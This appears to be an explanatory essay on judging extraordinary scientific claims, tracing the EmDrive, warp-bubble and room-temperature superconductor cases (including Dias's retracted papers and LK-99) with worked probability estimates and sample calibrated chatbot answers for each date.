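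White, March and colleagues, in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, propose that momentum balances because the cavity pushes against the quantum vacuum, the background activity that quantum theory predicts even in empty space, and leaves a wake in it. In standard theory, however, the vacuum looks the same to every observer moving at a steady speed, so it offers nothing to push against. Millis, Hathaway and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertain Propulsion Breakthroughs?*, a review of the evidence by five specialists, judged the proposed explanations unsound. Marc Millis used to run NASA's Breakthrough Propulsion Physics project, so both sides of the dispute had ties to NASA.

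### 2014: the control that also moved

NASA set up Eagleworks, White's small laboratory at Johnson Space Center, in 2011. Its main instrument is a torsion pendulum, a horizontal arm that turns on flexible bearings. The device being tested sits at one end of the arm. Any force on it swings the arm slightly, and an optical sensor measures the movement. Before and after each run, the team applies a known electric force to measure how far a given force moves the arm.

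In the summer of 2014, the team released the abstract of a conference paper reporting 30 to 50 micronewtons of force from a microwave cavity supplied by the company Cannae. The force was not attributable to any "classical electromagnetic phenomenon", according to the abstract. Wall wrote in *'Impossible' Space Engine May Actually Work, NASA Test Suggests* that the result suggested the technology works. But the abstract also disclosed that a second device, built to produce no thrust, had produced some as well.

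Cannae's device is a relative of the EmDrive: a flat, round cavity with slots cut into one side. Cannae's theory was that the slots would unbalance the forces inside, so the team needed a comparison device without them. The full paper, Brady, White and colleagues, in *Anomalous Thrust Production from an RF Test Device*, gives these results:

| Device on the arm | Direction | Runs | Mean force (micronewtons) |
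|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity with slots | Forward | 5 | 40.0 |
| Cavity with slots | Reverse | 1 | 48.5 |
| Cavity without slots | Forward | 4 | 40.7 |
| Cavity without slots | Reverse | 1 | 22.5 |
| Plain electrical resistor | n/a | 2 | 0 |

The slots made no difference, which should have ended Cannae's theory. The team concluded instead that both cavities were producing thrust, perhaps in the tube that fed in the microwaves, which contained a plastic plug in both versions. The resistor runs gave this some support by showing that switching on the power did not move the arm by itself. But a resistor doesn't heat up in the same places as a microwave cavity or leak microwaves in the same way, so an ordinary effect common to both cavities could still have moved the arm. Because the control had failed, the simplest conclusion was that the experiment was measuring something other than thrust.

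The team also tested a tapered cavity, the EmDrive proper, and recorded an average force of 91 micronewtons at 17 watts. This time the resistor did produce a force, of 9.6 micronewtons. The team traced this force to the current in a power cable, whose magnetic field acted on the magnets that steady the arm, and subtracted it. A computer model based on the vacuum theory came close to the measured force for two of the three microwave patterns tested, but for the main one it predicted 313 micronewtons instead of 91. The team ran all these tests in air because the amplifiers could not run in a vacuum.

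The paper nevertheless ends with plans for crewed missions to Mars and to the moons of Saturn. These assume 0.4 newtons per kilowatt, about 19 times the best ratio the team had measured. The NASA team also leaned on another institution's reputation, citing much larger forces reported by what it called "a highly regarded aerospace engineering university in China". Millis and colleagues later reviewed the Chinese papers and had no confidence in the data. One of the reviewers, Martin Tajmar of the Technical University of Dresden, had also learned that the Chinese thrust fell by more than a factor of ten when the device ran on batteries instead of external cables.

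A chatbot asked in August 2014 whether the engine worked could have answered from the abstract and the paper alone:

> Almost certainly not. A small NASA team has measured a force equal to the weight of about four milligrams from a closed microwave cavity. A second cavity, built to produce no force, produced just as much, so the design doesn't explain the result. The cause is unknown. The team plans to have other laboratories check the measurement.

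### 2016: a better experiment

For the 2016 paper, the team ran the test in a vacuum, which removed one obvious objection. They powered a tapered copper cavity about 23 centimetres long at 40, 60 and 80 watts, with three runs facing forward and three facing backward at each power. The 18 measured forces ranged from 30 to 128 micronewtons, and a straight line fitted to them gave the ratio of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt. In three more runs, the team pointed the cavity along the arm, so that thrust could not turn the arm, and saw only a slow drift.

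This was a clear improvement. Millis admitted that it made him question his earlier view that the EmDrive data came entirely from error and wishful thinking. But the force did not rise with power as the team's straight line implied. When the power went up by a third, from 60 to 80 watts, the average force rose only from 86 to 88 micronewtons. Runs at about 60 watts ranged from 43 to 128 micronewtons, even though the stated error on each measurement was plus or minus 6. Either the thrust depended on something the team was not controlling, or the true error was several times larger than the stated one.

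### Heat, cables and a drifting balance

The team itself reported that heat moved the arm slightly more than the supposed thrust did. The amplifier sat on the arm next to the cavity, with an aluminium heat sink to cool it. As the heat sink warmed, it expanded and shifted the assembly's weight, which swung the arm in the same direction as thrust would have.

The team separated the two effects by assuming that thrust would appear quickly and heat slowly. They fitted a straight line to the later part of each curve, shifted it down to meet the point where the power came on, and counted the gap between the original and shifted lines as thrust. For one 60-watt run, this gave 106 micronewtons. The journal's reviewers suggested a different method, which gave 124 micronewtons for the same run, a difference of three times the stated error. The arm also took about 20 seconds to reach what the team identified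 as full thrust. They attributed the delay to the heavy load on the arm, but a slow balance makes it harder to tell a sudden push from gradual warming.

Turning a device round usually exposes a false force, because real thrust reverses and many errors don't. Here the heat sink turned with the cavity, so the thermal drift reversed too. Pointing the cavity along the arm also changed how the assembly's shifting weight acted on the arm, so those runs were not a clean check either. Millis and colleagues found that the arm's total movement in those runs was about the same as in the thrust runs. The arm moved about half as fast, which is the best evidence for real thrust in the paper. However, the known calibration force also moved the arm at a different speed in that position, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

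The cables could also have caused the force, since they had already produced a false one in 2014. White's team argued that the cables ran the same way in all three positions, so a magnetic force would have looked the same in each, but the measured force differed. The reviewers objected that the team had not repeated the resistor test. Another critique, on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams (2017), questioned the electrical contacts. Current reached the arm through brass screws dipped in small cups of liquid metal. Unless those cups sit exactly on the arm's axis, currents in the liquid can push the arm sideways, and White's paper doesn't describe how the cups were arranged.

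The balance often failed to return to its starting position, even after calibration. On windy days, waves in Galveston Bay and the Gulf of Mexico shook it enough that the team did not run vacuum tests. The reviewers also thought the team had mostly ignored the effects of slight tilting.

White and colleagues list many of these problems themselves. They recommend a different kind of balance to "definitively rule out thermal" effects, which their own had not done. Millis and colleagues concluded that the data might show a new effect but were "not sufficient evidence" for one. A warm amplifier could easily cause the movement, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a new effect is only a few decibans.

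NASA's connection with the work was real. All the authors worked at Johnson Space Center, and the paper thanks the agency for "organizational and institutional support". But in May 2015 NASA headquarters had told NASA Watch, a news site that follows the agency, that it was "not working on 'warp drive' technology". Eighteen months later the *Mirror*, a British tabloid, reported that NASA had built "a working 'warp drive'", as Physics Today recounts. The device was not a warp drive, and the agency had never said it worked. The answer in December 2016 should have been a little longer than the one from 2014, but hardly more hopeful:

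> The EmDrive is very unlikely to work. NASA engineers have published a peer-reviewed measurement of a tiny force in a vacuum, which rules out air currents. But heat moved their balance by more than the claimed thrust, and they haven't ruled out heat as the cause. If the engine worked, it would overturn the conservation of momentum, and this evidence is far too weak for that. NASA itself has not endorsed the result.

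### Dresden, 2018 and 2021

Tajmar's group at TU Dresden looks for unconventional ideas that might make it possible to travel to the stars within a human lifetime, the goal given on its *Breakthrough Propulsion Physics* page. It was not out to debunk the EmDrive. The group has also had to give up a promising result of its own. It once saw odd signals near spinning, very cold rings, but over several years they sank below the noise as the group improved its protection against vibration and heat.

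In 2018 the group reported its first results from a new series of EmDrive tests. In the most revealing test, it turned on the system but let almost no microwaves into the cavity, and the device still appeared to produce thrust (Drake, 2018, *NASA's 'Impossible' Space Engine Tested*). That result is very hard to reconcile with a force that comes from the microwaves. The group tentatively blamed the Earth's magnetic field acting on the power cables, and planned to shield the device with a metal that blocks magnetic fields.

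Jim Woodward, who had invented a propellantless thruster of his own, agreed that magnetism was the leading explanation but thought that at such low power any real signal would probably be lost in noise. Woodward had an interest in keeping the field alive, but Millis, who had doubted the NASA paper, made much the same objection. In Centauri Dreams' *Marc Millis on Mach Effect Thruster, EmDrive Tests* (2018), he told readers to treat press reports of firm conclusions as "highly suspect", since the group had used only 2 watts instead of the usual 60. A calibrated chatbot would have followed him in separating the question of whether the engine worked from the question of what had moved the balance:

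The EmDrive very probably doesn't work. A Dresden team found that its version seemed to produce thrust even when almost no microwaves entered the cavity. Magnetic forces on the power cables are the leading explanation, but the team used very low power and hasn't shielded the device yet, so the cause isn't settled.

In March 2021 Tajmar told a conference that the cause of the apparent thrust was "a thermal effect", as The Debrief reported. His group had copied the NASA configuration, because it was the best documented, and reproduced the thrust reading. When they changed how the cavity hung from the balance, the reading disappeared. A chatbot that had presented the magnetic explanation as fact in 2018 would have been right that the engine didn't work but wrong about why it had seemed to. Between 2014 and 2021, the already tiny probability that the EmDrive works shrank further, while the best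 explanation for the NASA result changed from "unknown" to "probably magnetism" to "heat".

Tajmar, Neunzig and Weikert published the peer-reviewed version, *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects*, in 2021. They built a new balance in which two horizontal platforms, joined by springs, shift sideways when pushed. Weight moving on a platform hardly affects the reading, whereas on a torsion arm it can look exactly like thrust. They also mounted the cavity on a bearing to remove most of the remaining thermal drift, and ran it from a battery so that no power cables ran from the laboratory to the balance.

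They found no thrust at any frequency they tried, including several resonances. Any remaining force had to be smaller than the force from a beam of light of the same power. They concluded that this rules out earlier results "by at least two orders of magnitude", a factor of 100. Tajmar had claimed three orders of magnitude at the conference, so a chatbot citing the talk instead of the article would have overstated the finding.

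The companion paper by Neunzig and colleagues describes the false forces that a balance of this type can produce. The largest came from wires interacting with a magnet in the pressure gauge. The magnets that damped the balance repelled the power lines, and the liquid-metal contacts produced a force that varied with the current. Eagleworks had also used magnetic damping and liquid-metal contacts, so the critics of the 2016 paper were right to worry about them, even though heat turned out to be the main source of error.

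A defender of the EmDrive could still say that Dresden tuned the cavity badly. White's team had warned that two well-tuned set-ups could give very different amounts of thrust. The objection would carry more weight if Dresden had tested only one frequency, or if the claimed force had held steady as the experiments improved. Instead it shrank each time:

| Test | Force per kilowatt (millinewtons) |
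|---|---|
| Chinese university, 2013, as cited by Brady and colleagues | About 1,000 at its peak |
| Eagleworks tapered cavity, 2014, in air | 3 to 21 |
| Eagleworks, 2016, in a vacuum | 1.2 |
| Dresden, 2021, battery-powered, in Tajmar and colleagues | None found; less than 0.0033 |

The devices differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But better equipment usually makes a real effect clearer and tends to shrink an error.

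The Dresden group also tested one of the theories put forward in defence of the drive. The physicist Mike McCulloch's theory of "quantised inertia" holds that an object's resistance to acceleration comes from a kind of radiation, and that an uneven cavity could exploit this. One prediction based on this theory was that a laser version would produce 0.1 newtons per watt, millions of times more than a beam of light. Neunzig and colleagues thought this figure came from confusing two measures of how well a cavity stores light. Their corrected prediction was still 100 to 1,000 times the push of the light itself. They tried lasers in metal cavities, between mirrors and in loops of optical fibre, and found no net thrust down to about a billionth of a newton.

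From July 2021, then, a chatbot could say "no" without much hedging:

> No. A small NASA team published a measurement of thrust in 2016, but researchers in Dresden rebuilt the set-up and traced the apparent thrust to heat. With a better balance and battery power, they found no force, though they could have detected one smaller than the push of an equally powerful beam of light.

### A warp bubble on paper

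In 1994, the physicist Miguel Alcubierre used general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to describe a bubble of space that could carry a ship faster than light. Space would shrink in front of the bubble and stretch behind it, while the ship stayed at rest inside. Nothing would overtake a light beam travelling beside it, so the idea doesn't break relativity's speed limit in the usual way. Alcubierre's description is a metric, a formula for distances and times throughout a region. Einstein's equations give the energy the region would have to contain. For this metric, the wall of the bubble would need negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space.

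Physicists know one way to get a little negative energy, the Casimir cavity, which DARPA paid White's team to study. The cavity is a narrow gap between two metal plates. Some of the fluctuations that quantum theory predicts in empty space don't fit in the gap, so it has less energy than the space outside, and the plates attract each other. Experimenters have measured this attraction, called the Casimir effect, many times.

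The team designed a pair of parallel plates with a row of tiny pillars between them to look for a brief electric field that White's theory of the vacuum predicted. To calculate the energy in the gap, they used worldline numerics, which averages over many random closed loops and checks which ones touch the metal. They noticed that a cross-section of the result resembled the pattern Alcubierre's bubble requires. They then modelled a simpler object, a sphere 1 micron across in the middle of a cylinder 4 microns across, and found a similar pattern in three dimensions. In their article, published in the *European Physical Journal C* in the summer of 2021, they called the match qualitative and suggested that experiments on a chip might look for tiny signs of the effect.

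A match in the shape of the energy distribution is very weak evidence of a warp bubble unless the magnitude also matches. For ideal metal plates 1 micron apart, the standard formula gives an energy density of about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre. A light-speed Alcubierre bubble with a wall 1 micron thick would need roughly −10⁵⁴ joules per cubic metre. The requirement is proportional to the square of the bubble's speed, so the energy between the plates could support only a bubble moving at less than 10⁻²⁰ metres per second, which would take some 500 years to cross the width of an atom. Even this speed is an overestimate, because the sphere and cylinder are made of solid material, whose ordinary positive energy would vastly outweigh the negative energy in the gap.

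The headline of The Debrief's December 2021 story went further than the journal article, but White had contributed to the overstatement. He told the site that his team had found "a real, albeit humble and tiny, warp bubble". He also made clear that they had not manufactured the sphere and cylinder. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel responded that nobody had created a warp bubble, by accident or otherwise. The site later conceded his point in a correction.

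Siegel had already criticised White in 2015, calling him "notorious for making extraordinary claims about warp drive and fictitious physics" in a passage that Physics Today quotes. A chatbot shouldn't dismiss a calculation because of a remark like that, but it can consider White's track record. By December 2021, the best-known experimental claim from his NASA laboratory had failed a careful replication. His years at NASA therefore gave readers no good reason to trust the new claim more than a stranger's.

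DARPA's funding and the journal's role were real, but NASA had no part in the work. Nobody had measured anything between the summer, when the article came out, and the headlines in December. The right answer was therefore the same on both dates:

> No one has made a warp bubble. Researchers calculated that a microscopic sphere inside a cylinder would have a pattern of negative energy shaped like the one a theoretical warp drive needs. They haven't built it, and the amount of energy is far too small to move anything. DARPA paid for the research that led to the calculation, but that doesn't mean DARPA has confirmed a warp drive.

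A chatbot could be fairly confident that such an object would contain some negative energy, because the Casimir effect is well established. It should have been almost certain that the object was not a useful warp drive. Another calculation would not change that judgement much, but a measurement of space bending around the device would.

### The next drive with a NASA name

Charles Buhler's propellantless drive, which uses electric fields instead of microwaves, received the same kind of headline. The case for it is weaker in one respect than the case for the EmDrive was in 2016, because Buhler developed his drive privately, while the EmDrive had been tested in a NASA laboratory and the results published in a journal.

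The Dresden group's list of publications includes two relevant experiments. In 2004, Tajmar traced a well-known claim about thrust from high voltage to "corona wind", a stream of charged air that pushes on the device. In 2020, he and a colleague tested whether a charged high-voltage capacitor, which stores electric charge, produces thrust, and reported strong limits on the theories proposed up to then. Neither experiment tested Buhler's drive, so neither refutes it, but they show that electric drives have their own sources of false thrust and that a laboratory can find them if it looks.

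A chatbot asked about Buhler's drive could answer:

> The drive almost certainly doesn't work. Its inventor is a NASA specialist in electric forces, but he developed it privately, and NASA hasn't endorsed it. To work, it would have to violate the conservation of momentum, and the apparent thrust of earlier devices of this kind came from ordinary causes. The evidence to look for is a test by an unconnected laboratory, in a vacuum and on battery power, in which the thrust remains when the thrust balance is changed and disappears when the drive is disabled.

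## The record of room-temperature superconductor claims

A room-temperature superconductor would break a temperature record, whereas the EmDrive could work only if the conservation of momentum were wrong. Claims about such superconductors therefore start from a much higher prior, and a respected name can make them more likely true than not. Between 2020 and 2023, *Nature* published two such claims from Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, and later retracted both. In 2015 it had published a German laboratory's claim of a record superconducting temperature, which held up. The claim about LK-99, a material from a small Korean company, had almost no institutional prestige behind it and failed within weeks.

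### What a laboratory has to show

In an ordinary wire, electrons bump into the metal's atoms and lose energy. In a superconductor below its critical temperature, the electrons pair up and flow without losing any. Heat breaks up the pairs, so most superconductors need extreme cold. But no known law puts the limit below room temperature, about 293 kelvin (K) or 20 °C. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed that a lattice of hydrogen atoms could hold the pairs together at much higher temperatures, as Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductivity Claim Falls Apart* explains. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate fast, and these vibrations bind the electrons.

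Hydrogen becomes a metal only under enormous pressure, so experimenters began squeezing hydrides, compounds of hydrogen with other elements, between the tips of two diamonds. By 2019 a hydride of lanthanum had superconducted at about 250 K. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* that theorists have since predicted a hydride of lithium and magnesium that would superconduct at 351 K or more.

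These hydrides need well over a million times atmospheric pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record in 2020 was still only 133 K, set in 1993. A reader in 2020 might therefore have given a prior of 10% to a room-temperature claim at extreme pressure, 1% to one at modest pressure, and one in a thousand to one at ordinary pressure. These figures are rough, but even the lowest is a thousand times the one-in-a-million prior given to a reactionless drive.

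To prove superconductivity, physicists look for electrical resistance that falls to zero as a sample cools, and for the Meissner effect, in which a superconductor pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. Resistance alone can mislead, because a short circuit between the electrodes looks like zero resistance, and some ordinary materials conduct much better after their structure changes. The Meissner effect is harder to mimic but also harder to detect, because a sample in a diamond press may be only 10 to 20 micrometres across and the metal around it produces its own magnetic signals. Many teams instead apply a magnetic field and check that the critical temperature falls, since a field breaks up the electron pairs that carry the supercurrent. Superconductivity also has to appear in new samples, preferably made by another laboratory.

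### Carbon, sulphur and hydrogen

In October 2020 Dias and his colleagues reported that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen (CSH) superconducted at about 15 °C, about 30 degrees above the lanthanum record. The pressure was 267 gigapascals, roughly three quarters of that in the Earth's core. Ion Errea, a theorist in Spain who had no part in the work, told Quanta Magazine that this was "the first time we can really claim" room-temperature superconductivity. But the team did not know how the atoms were arranged, or even the compound's exact formula.

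A likelihood ratio of 50, which suits a clear result from a well-run laboratory, would have raised the 10% prior to 85%. CSH deserved less, because the team could not say exactly what it had made and the paper left out the raw magnetic data. A ratio of 15 gives 62%. In October 2020, a calibrated chatbot could have said:

> Superconductivity may well be possible at room temperature, but only under extremely high pressure. A University of Rochester team has reported it at about 15 °C in a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen. The claim is plausible because related compounds already superconduct at around −20 °C. No other laboratory has repeated the result yet, and the team doesn't know the material's exact formula.

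This answer gave a 62% probability to a claim that was false, but that doesn't make it badly calibrated, because almost four in ten claims that deserve 62% will be false.

The journal's approval was weaker evidence than outsiders could tell. For *Superconductivity scandal* (Garisto, 2024), *Nature*'s news team, which is independent of the journal's editors, obtained the confidential referees' reports. Two of the three referees worried about the missing chemical structure, and only one supported publication after three rounds of review. Five specialists who read the reports for the news team shared some of these concerns but thought the decision to publish was not unreasonable.

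The university's name also meant less than it seemed to, because the crucial measurements may not have been made there. Dias's students told Garisto that they had made CSH samples but had never taken measurements showing superconductivity. Dias sent them the manuscript at 5.13 p.m. on 21 July 2020 and submitted it to *Nature* at 8.26 p.m. When they asked about the data, they say, he told them he had collected it before he came to Rochester.

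Washington State University's *WSU graduate recognized as Time100 Next innovator* (March 2021) celebrated his place on a *Time* magazine list of rising leaders. A chatbot should not have counted this as further support for his claim, because the magazine had not tested the material.

### The background dispute

In November 2020 Jorge Hirsch, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, asked for the unprocessed magnetic data, and the authors refused, according to Chemistry World. *Nature* then added a note to the paper about undeclared restrictions on access to its data. Hirsch was hardly neutral, since he has long argued that the standard theory of superconductivity is wrong, but he was asking for data that anyone could check. If researchers with sound data refuse such a request one time in three, and researchers with unsound data refuse nine times in ten, the refusal alone would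 have lowered the claim's probability from 62% to 38%.

Dias and Ashkan Salamat, his collaborator at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, released the raw data more than a year later. In this kind of experiment, the instrument records a voltage from the sample together with a background from everything around it, which can drown out the sample. Researchers sometimes estimate the background and subtract it:

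*published signal = raw data − background*

The two authors now described an elaborate subtraction that did not match the procedure in the paper. Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel, a retired professor at the University of Geneva, also found that the gaps between data points were exact multiples of 0.16555 nanovolts. Ordinary measurement noise would have made the gaps less regular. Dias and Salamat replied that the subtraction had caused this pattern.

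*Nature* asked four new referees to review the paper. Two found no evidence of misconduct. The other two, the physicists James Hamlin and Brad Ramshaw, found serious problems. Hamlin proposed that Dias had produced the "raw" data by adding noise to the published signal. Ramshaw told the editors that the simplest conclusion was that the data were "generated by hand and not actually measured". Hirsch and van der Marel, using a different analysis, also concluded that the raw data came from the published data.

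*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 September 2022. The editors wrote only that problems with the magnetic data undermined confidence in it, and did not mention fabrication. Dias publicly blamed an obscure technical disagreement.

A retraction removes evidence for a claim but does not show that the claim is false. The retraction alone should have returned the probability for CSH to its 10% prior. Failed replications lowered it further. Mikhail Eremets, whose group at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz had set earlier hydride records, told Quanta Magazine that he had spent half a year trying to reproduce the result. Some of his samples superconducted, but only up to −73 °C. A group led by Alexander Goncharov at the Carnegie Institution for Science followed the recipe but could not make the reported material. If each group had a 60% chance of reproducing a real effect, their two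 failures would lower the probability from 10% to about 2%.

> There's no good evidence that this hydride superconducts at room temperature. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper because of problems with its magnetic data, and two experienced groups could not reproduce the result, though the authors stand by it. Other hydrides may still turn out to superconduct at room temperature under high pressure.

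A model that had learned about CSH from the headlines of 2020 might still have said "yes" at this point.

### A second material in the same journal

On 8 March 2023, less than six months after the retraction, *Nature* published another claim by Dias's team, that lutetium hydride with a little nitrogen superconducted at 21 °C and about 1 gigapascal. That pressure is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure, but less than a hundredth of what earlier hydrides had needed. The team reported a drop in resistance, a peak in the material's heat capacity and a direct measurement of the Meissner effect.

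The ten experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine for *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* ranged from thrilled to dismissive. Some relied on the journal. Nilesh Salke, who had helped Dias with new CSH measurements, was confident that the editor and reviewers "must have grilled them". Eremets, who had failed to reproduce the first claim, found a second retraction hard to imagine. Hirsch agreed that the evidence was extensive if taken at face value, but said he did not believe anything these authors said.

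These experts disagreed mainly about the source, so Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable sources is useful. In that model, a report from a team with a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 46, which would raise a 1% prior to 32%. After the retraction and the public accusations of fabrication, a reader might have put the team's reliability at 50% instead of 90%. An unreliable team that specialises in room-temperature superconductors would also be likely to report one whether or not it had found one, say 90% of the time instead of 20%. The ratio is then only 2.1, and the claim's probability rises from 1% to 2%. *Nature*'s review of the second paper could have justified a somewhat higher figure, but only if the journal had checked where the data came from.

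The material's chemistry also gave reason for doubt, apart from any concerns about Dias. Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study* reports that Artem Oganov, a materials scientist in Moscow, argued that with three hydrogen atoms for each lutetium atom, the lutetium would give up its electrons and form a kind of salt. Such a material would be an insulator or a very poor metal. Dias declined to send out samples, citing intellectual property. He and Salamat had founded a company, Unearthly Materials, to develop their superconductors.

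In March 2023 a chatbot could have explained why a strong-looking paper deserved so little confidence:

> The material is probably not a room-temperature superconductor. The new paper reports all the standard signs of superconductivity, but *Nature* retracted this team's last claim, and other physicists have accused the team of inventing data. The team won't send samples to other laboratories. Dozens of laboratories can work at this pressure, though, so independent tests should come within months.

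Many groups made their own samples and failed to reproduce the result. One laboratory reported partial success, but it used a sample from Rochester, so its result could not show that the published recipe works. Critics also said the team might have subtracted a background from a key resistance plot, which should not be necessary in that kind of measurement. In August, *Physical Review Letters* retracted a different paper by Dias and Salamat after the journal's investigators found what two of them called "apparent data fabrication", according to Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct*.

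Eight of the lutetium paper's eleven authors, including Salamat, then asked *Nature* to withdraw it. They said the paper misrepresented where the materials came from, what measurements the team had made and how the team had processed the data. *Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November 2023. From that date a chatbot could simply answer "no" and give the eight authors' request as the main reason.

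### What the journal and the university checked

*Nature*'s referees could check whether a manuscript's data supported its conclusions, but they could not watch the experiments. After the second retraction, Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, said that peer review cannot detect whether a paper accurately describes the research behind it. He told Garisto that the host institution is better placed to investigate misconduct.

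*Nature* found the problem with CSH once it asked specialists to compare the raw data with the published curves, but its retraction notice left out what they had found. Dias said that the journal had spent most of a year reviewing the lutetium paper, so it was probably considering his second claim while it retracted the first. Readers of the second paper knew about Hirsch's accusations, but not that two of the journal's referees had found similar problems.

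Rochester held two inquiries while *Nature* was investigating CSH and a third after the retraction, and said that none found evidence of misconduct. Students who worked in the laboratory told Garisto that nobody had interviewed them and that they had not known about the inquiries. If such an inquiry always clears an innocent researcher and clears a guilty one 80% of the time, a finding of no misconduct has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, or about one deciban, in favour of innocence. Three inquiries that all skip the same interviews provide little more evidence than one inquiry does.

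In the summer of 2023, Rochester took away Dias's students and laboratories and brought in three scientists from outside the university, who spent ten months investigating 16 allegations. Inside Higher Ed reports that this time the investigators interviewed the students. According to a physicist's blog at the University of Göttingen (2024), the students could not connect the published data with their own measurements.

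The investigators concluded that Dias had plagiarized and had fabricated and falsified data related to four papers, including both *Nature* papers. Their report would probably have stayed confidential, but Dias sued the university, which filed the whole report as a court exhibit, as Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Superconductivity Physicist's Lawsuit Against University* recounts. In April 2024, a judge dismissed the lawsuit as premature.

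Two months later *Physical Review Letters* retracted a paper on yttrium hydride, which Retraction Watch counted as Dias's fifth retraction in *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper*. The journal had repeatedly tried and failed to locate the raw data. Dias, who had supplied the disputed figures, was the only author to object. Garisto (2024) reported in *Superconductivity researcher who committed misconduct exits university* that Dias no longer worked at Rochester by November 2024. Dias has denied manipulating data.

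By 2026 specialists no longer counted Dias's materials, CSH and lutetium hydride, among the records. Song and colleagues call their own 2025 result the first room-temperature superconductor. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) includes neither of Dias's materials in its history of record temperatures. A chatbot asked about these materials in 2026 should say that *Nature* retracted both papers, that a university investigation found fabricated data, and that Dias denies wrongdoing.

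### LK-99

In July 2023 a team at a start-up in Seoul announced that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C (400 K). That would have tripled the ambient-pressure record of 133 K. The team posted its claim as preprints, without the backing of a famous university or journal.

The claim deserved little confidence mainly because of the size of that step. With a prior of one in a thousand and a likelihood ratio of 5, which suits an unknown laboratory, LK-99 had about a 0.5% chance of being a superconductor. If a famous laboratory had reported the same data with a ratio of 50, the figure would still have been only 5%. A useful answer in July would have told the user when to ask again:

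> Almost certainly not, but we should know soon. The team claims superconductivity at a far higher temperature than anyone has reached at normal pressure, and no other laboratory has confirmed it. The recipe is simple and public, and many groups are already trying it.

The recipe for LK-99 needed only a furnace and some common chemicals, and many people tried it. It produced copper sulphide as an impurity. Copper sulphide changes structure at about 104 °C and its resistance drops sharply, close to the temperature at which the Korean team had seen a sharp drop in LK-99's resistance. Researchers in Beijing measured this effect in copper sulphide. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart then grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators. By mid-August 2023, a chatbot could say that LK-99 was not a superconductor and explain why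 it had looked like one.

### Hydrogen sulphide at 203 K

Eremets's group reported in *Nature* in 2015 that hydrogen sulphide becomes a superconductor at 203 K (−70 °C) under about 150 gigapascals of pressure. The previous record was 164 K, in a compressed copper oxide.

This claim also came from a respected institution in a famous journal, and a chatbot that distrusted such announcements would have dismissed it. But there were good reasons to take it seriously in 2015. Theorists at Jilin University in China had already calculated that a compressed compound with three hydrogen atoms for each sulphur atom would superconduct at around 200 K. Eremets's team measured both the resistance and the magnetic response. When it replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form of the same element, the critical temperature fell, as the theory predicts for heavier atoms. With a 10% prior and a likelihood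 ratio of 50, the claim had an 85% chance of being right:

> The material probably does superconduct at −70 °C under enormous pressure. A Max Planck group has measured both zero resistance and a magnetic signal, and the result is close to theorists' predictions. Other laboratories still need to confirm it.

The first confirmation was only partly independent, because the physicists at Osaka University worked with Eremets's group. They measured the resistance and crystal structure of compressed samples and matched the superconductivity to the predicted compound. In 2019 an experimental team at Jilin reported a magnetic signal of superconductivity in its own sulphur hydride at up to 183 K. The lower figure was not a serious problem, because the critical temperature varies with pressure and sample quality. By then a chatbot could have answered "yes" with little hedging.

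Later experiments also supported claims of superconductivity in related compounds. Two groups reported it in lanthanum hydride within a few years of the sulphur result. While testing their equipment, Song and colleagues later measured a transition temperature of 248 K in their own lanthanum hydride, close to the original 250 K.

### Prestige, openness and speed

The table treats Dias's two materials separately, because other laboratories could test the second much more easily.

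| Claim | Name behind it | Access for other researchers | Time to a verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide, 2015 | Max Planck, *Nature* | Method that others could follow | About a year for partly independent tests, four for a separate team | Confirmed |
| CSH, 2020 | Rochester, *Nature* | Raw magnetic data withheld for over a year | Two years | Retracted, not reproduced |
| Lutetium hydride, 2023 | Rochester, *Nature* | Samples withheld | Eight months | Retracted, not reproduced from the recipe |
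| LK-99, 2023 | Start-up, preprints | Simple public recipe | Weeks | Not a superconductor |

*Nature* published both the hydrogen sulphide result and the two that failed, so its name doesn't help distinguish them. The four claims were chosen because they became famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often *Nature*'s papers are wrong. That requires studies of many papers.

Openness did not guarantee that a claim was true either. LK-99 had the most accessible recipe of the four and was still wrong, though the recipe let other people find the mistake quickly. Withholding data is a warning sign partly because it delays that check, and it should lower a chatbot's confidence even before anybody finds an error.

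Claims that were harder to test also took longer to settle. Hamlin told Quanta Magazine that only a handful of groups could reach the pressures needed for CSH, compared with dozens for lutetium hydride. Two months without a replication is therefore strong evidence against an easily tested material like LK-99, but hardly any evidence against a hydride that requires 267 gigapascals.

### The records in 2026

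In March 2026 Deng and colleagues, most of them at the University of Houston, reported the first rise in the ambient-pressure record since 1993, from 133 K to 151 K, or −122 °C. They used the material that had held the old record, an oxide of mercury, barium, calcium and copper. Pressure is known to raise its critical temperature. The team compressed samples to between 10 and 30 gigapascals, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly, which preserved part of the gain. The rapid release probably leaves defects or strain in the crystal that keep it in its altered state.

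The paper describes four samples that superconducted at 147 to 151 K after this treatment. These are onset temperatures, at which the resistance starts to drop steeply, and it reaches zero only at a lower temperature. In one sample that the team removed from the press for magnetic tests, about 78% of the volume was superconducting, but only up to about 140 K, which is still above the old record. The sample may have lost some of the effect by warming up during the move. The altered state lasted at least three days at 77 K and degraded when the team warmed the material to room temperature.

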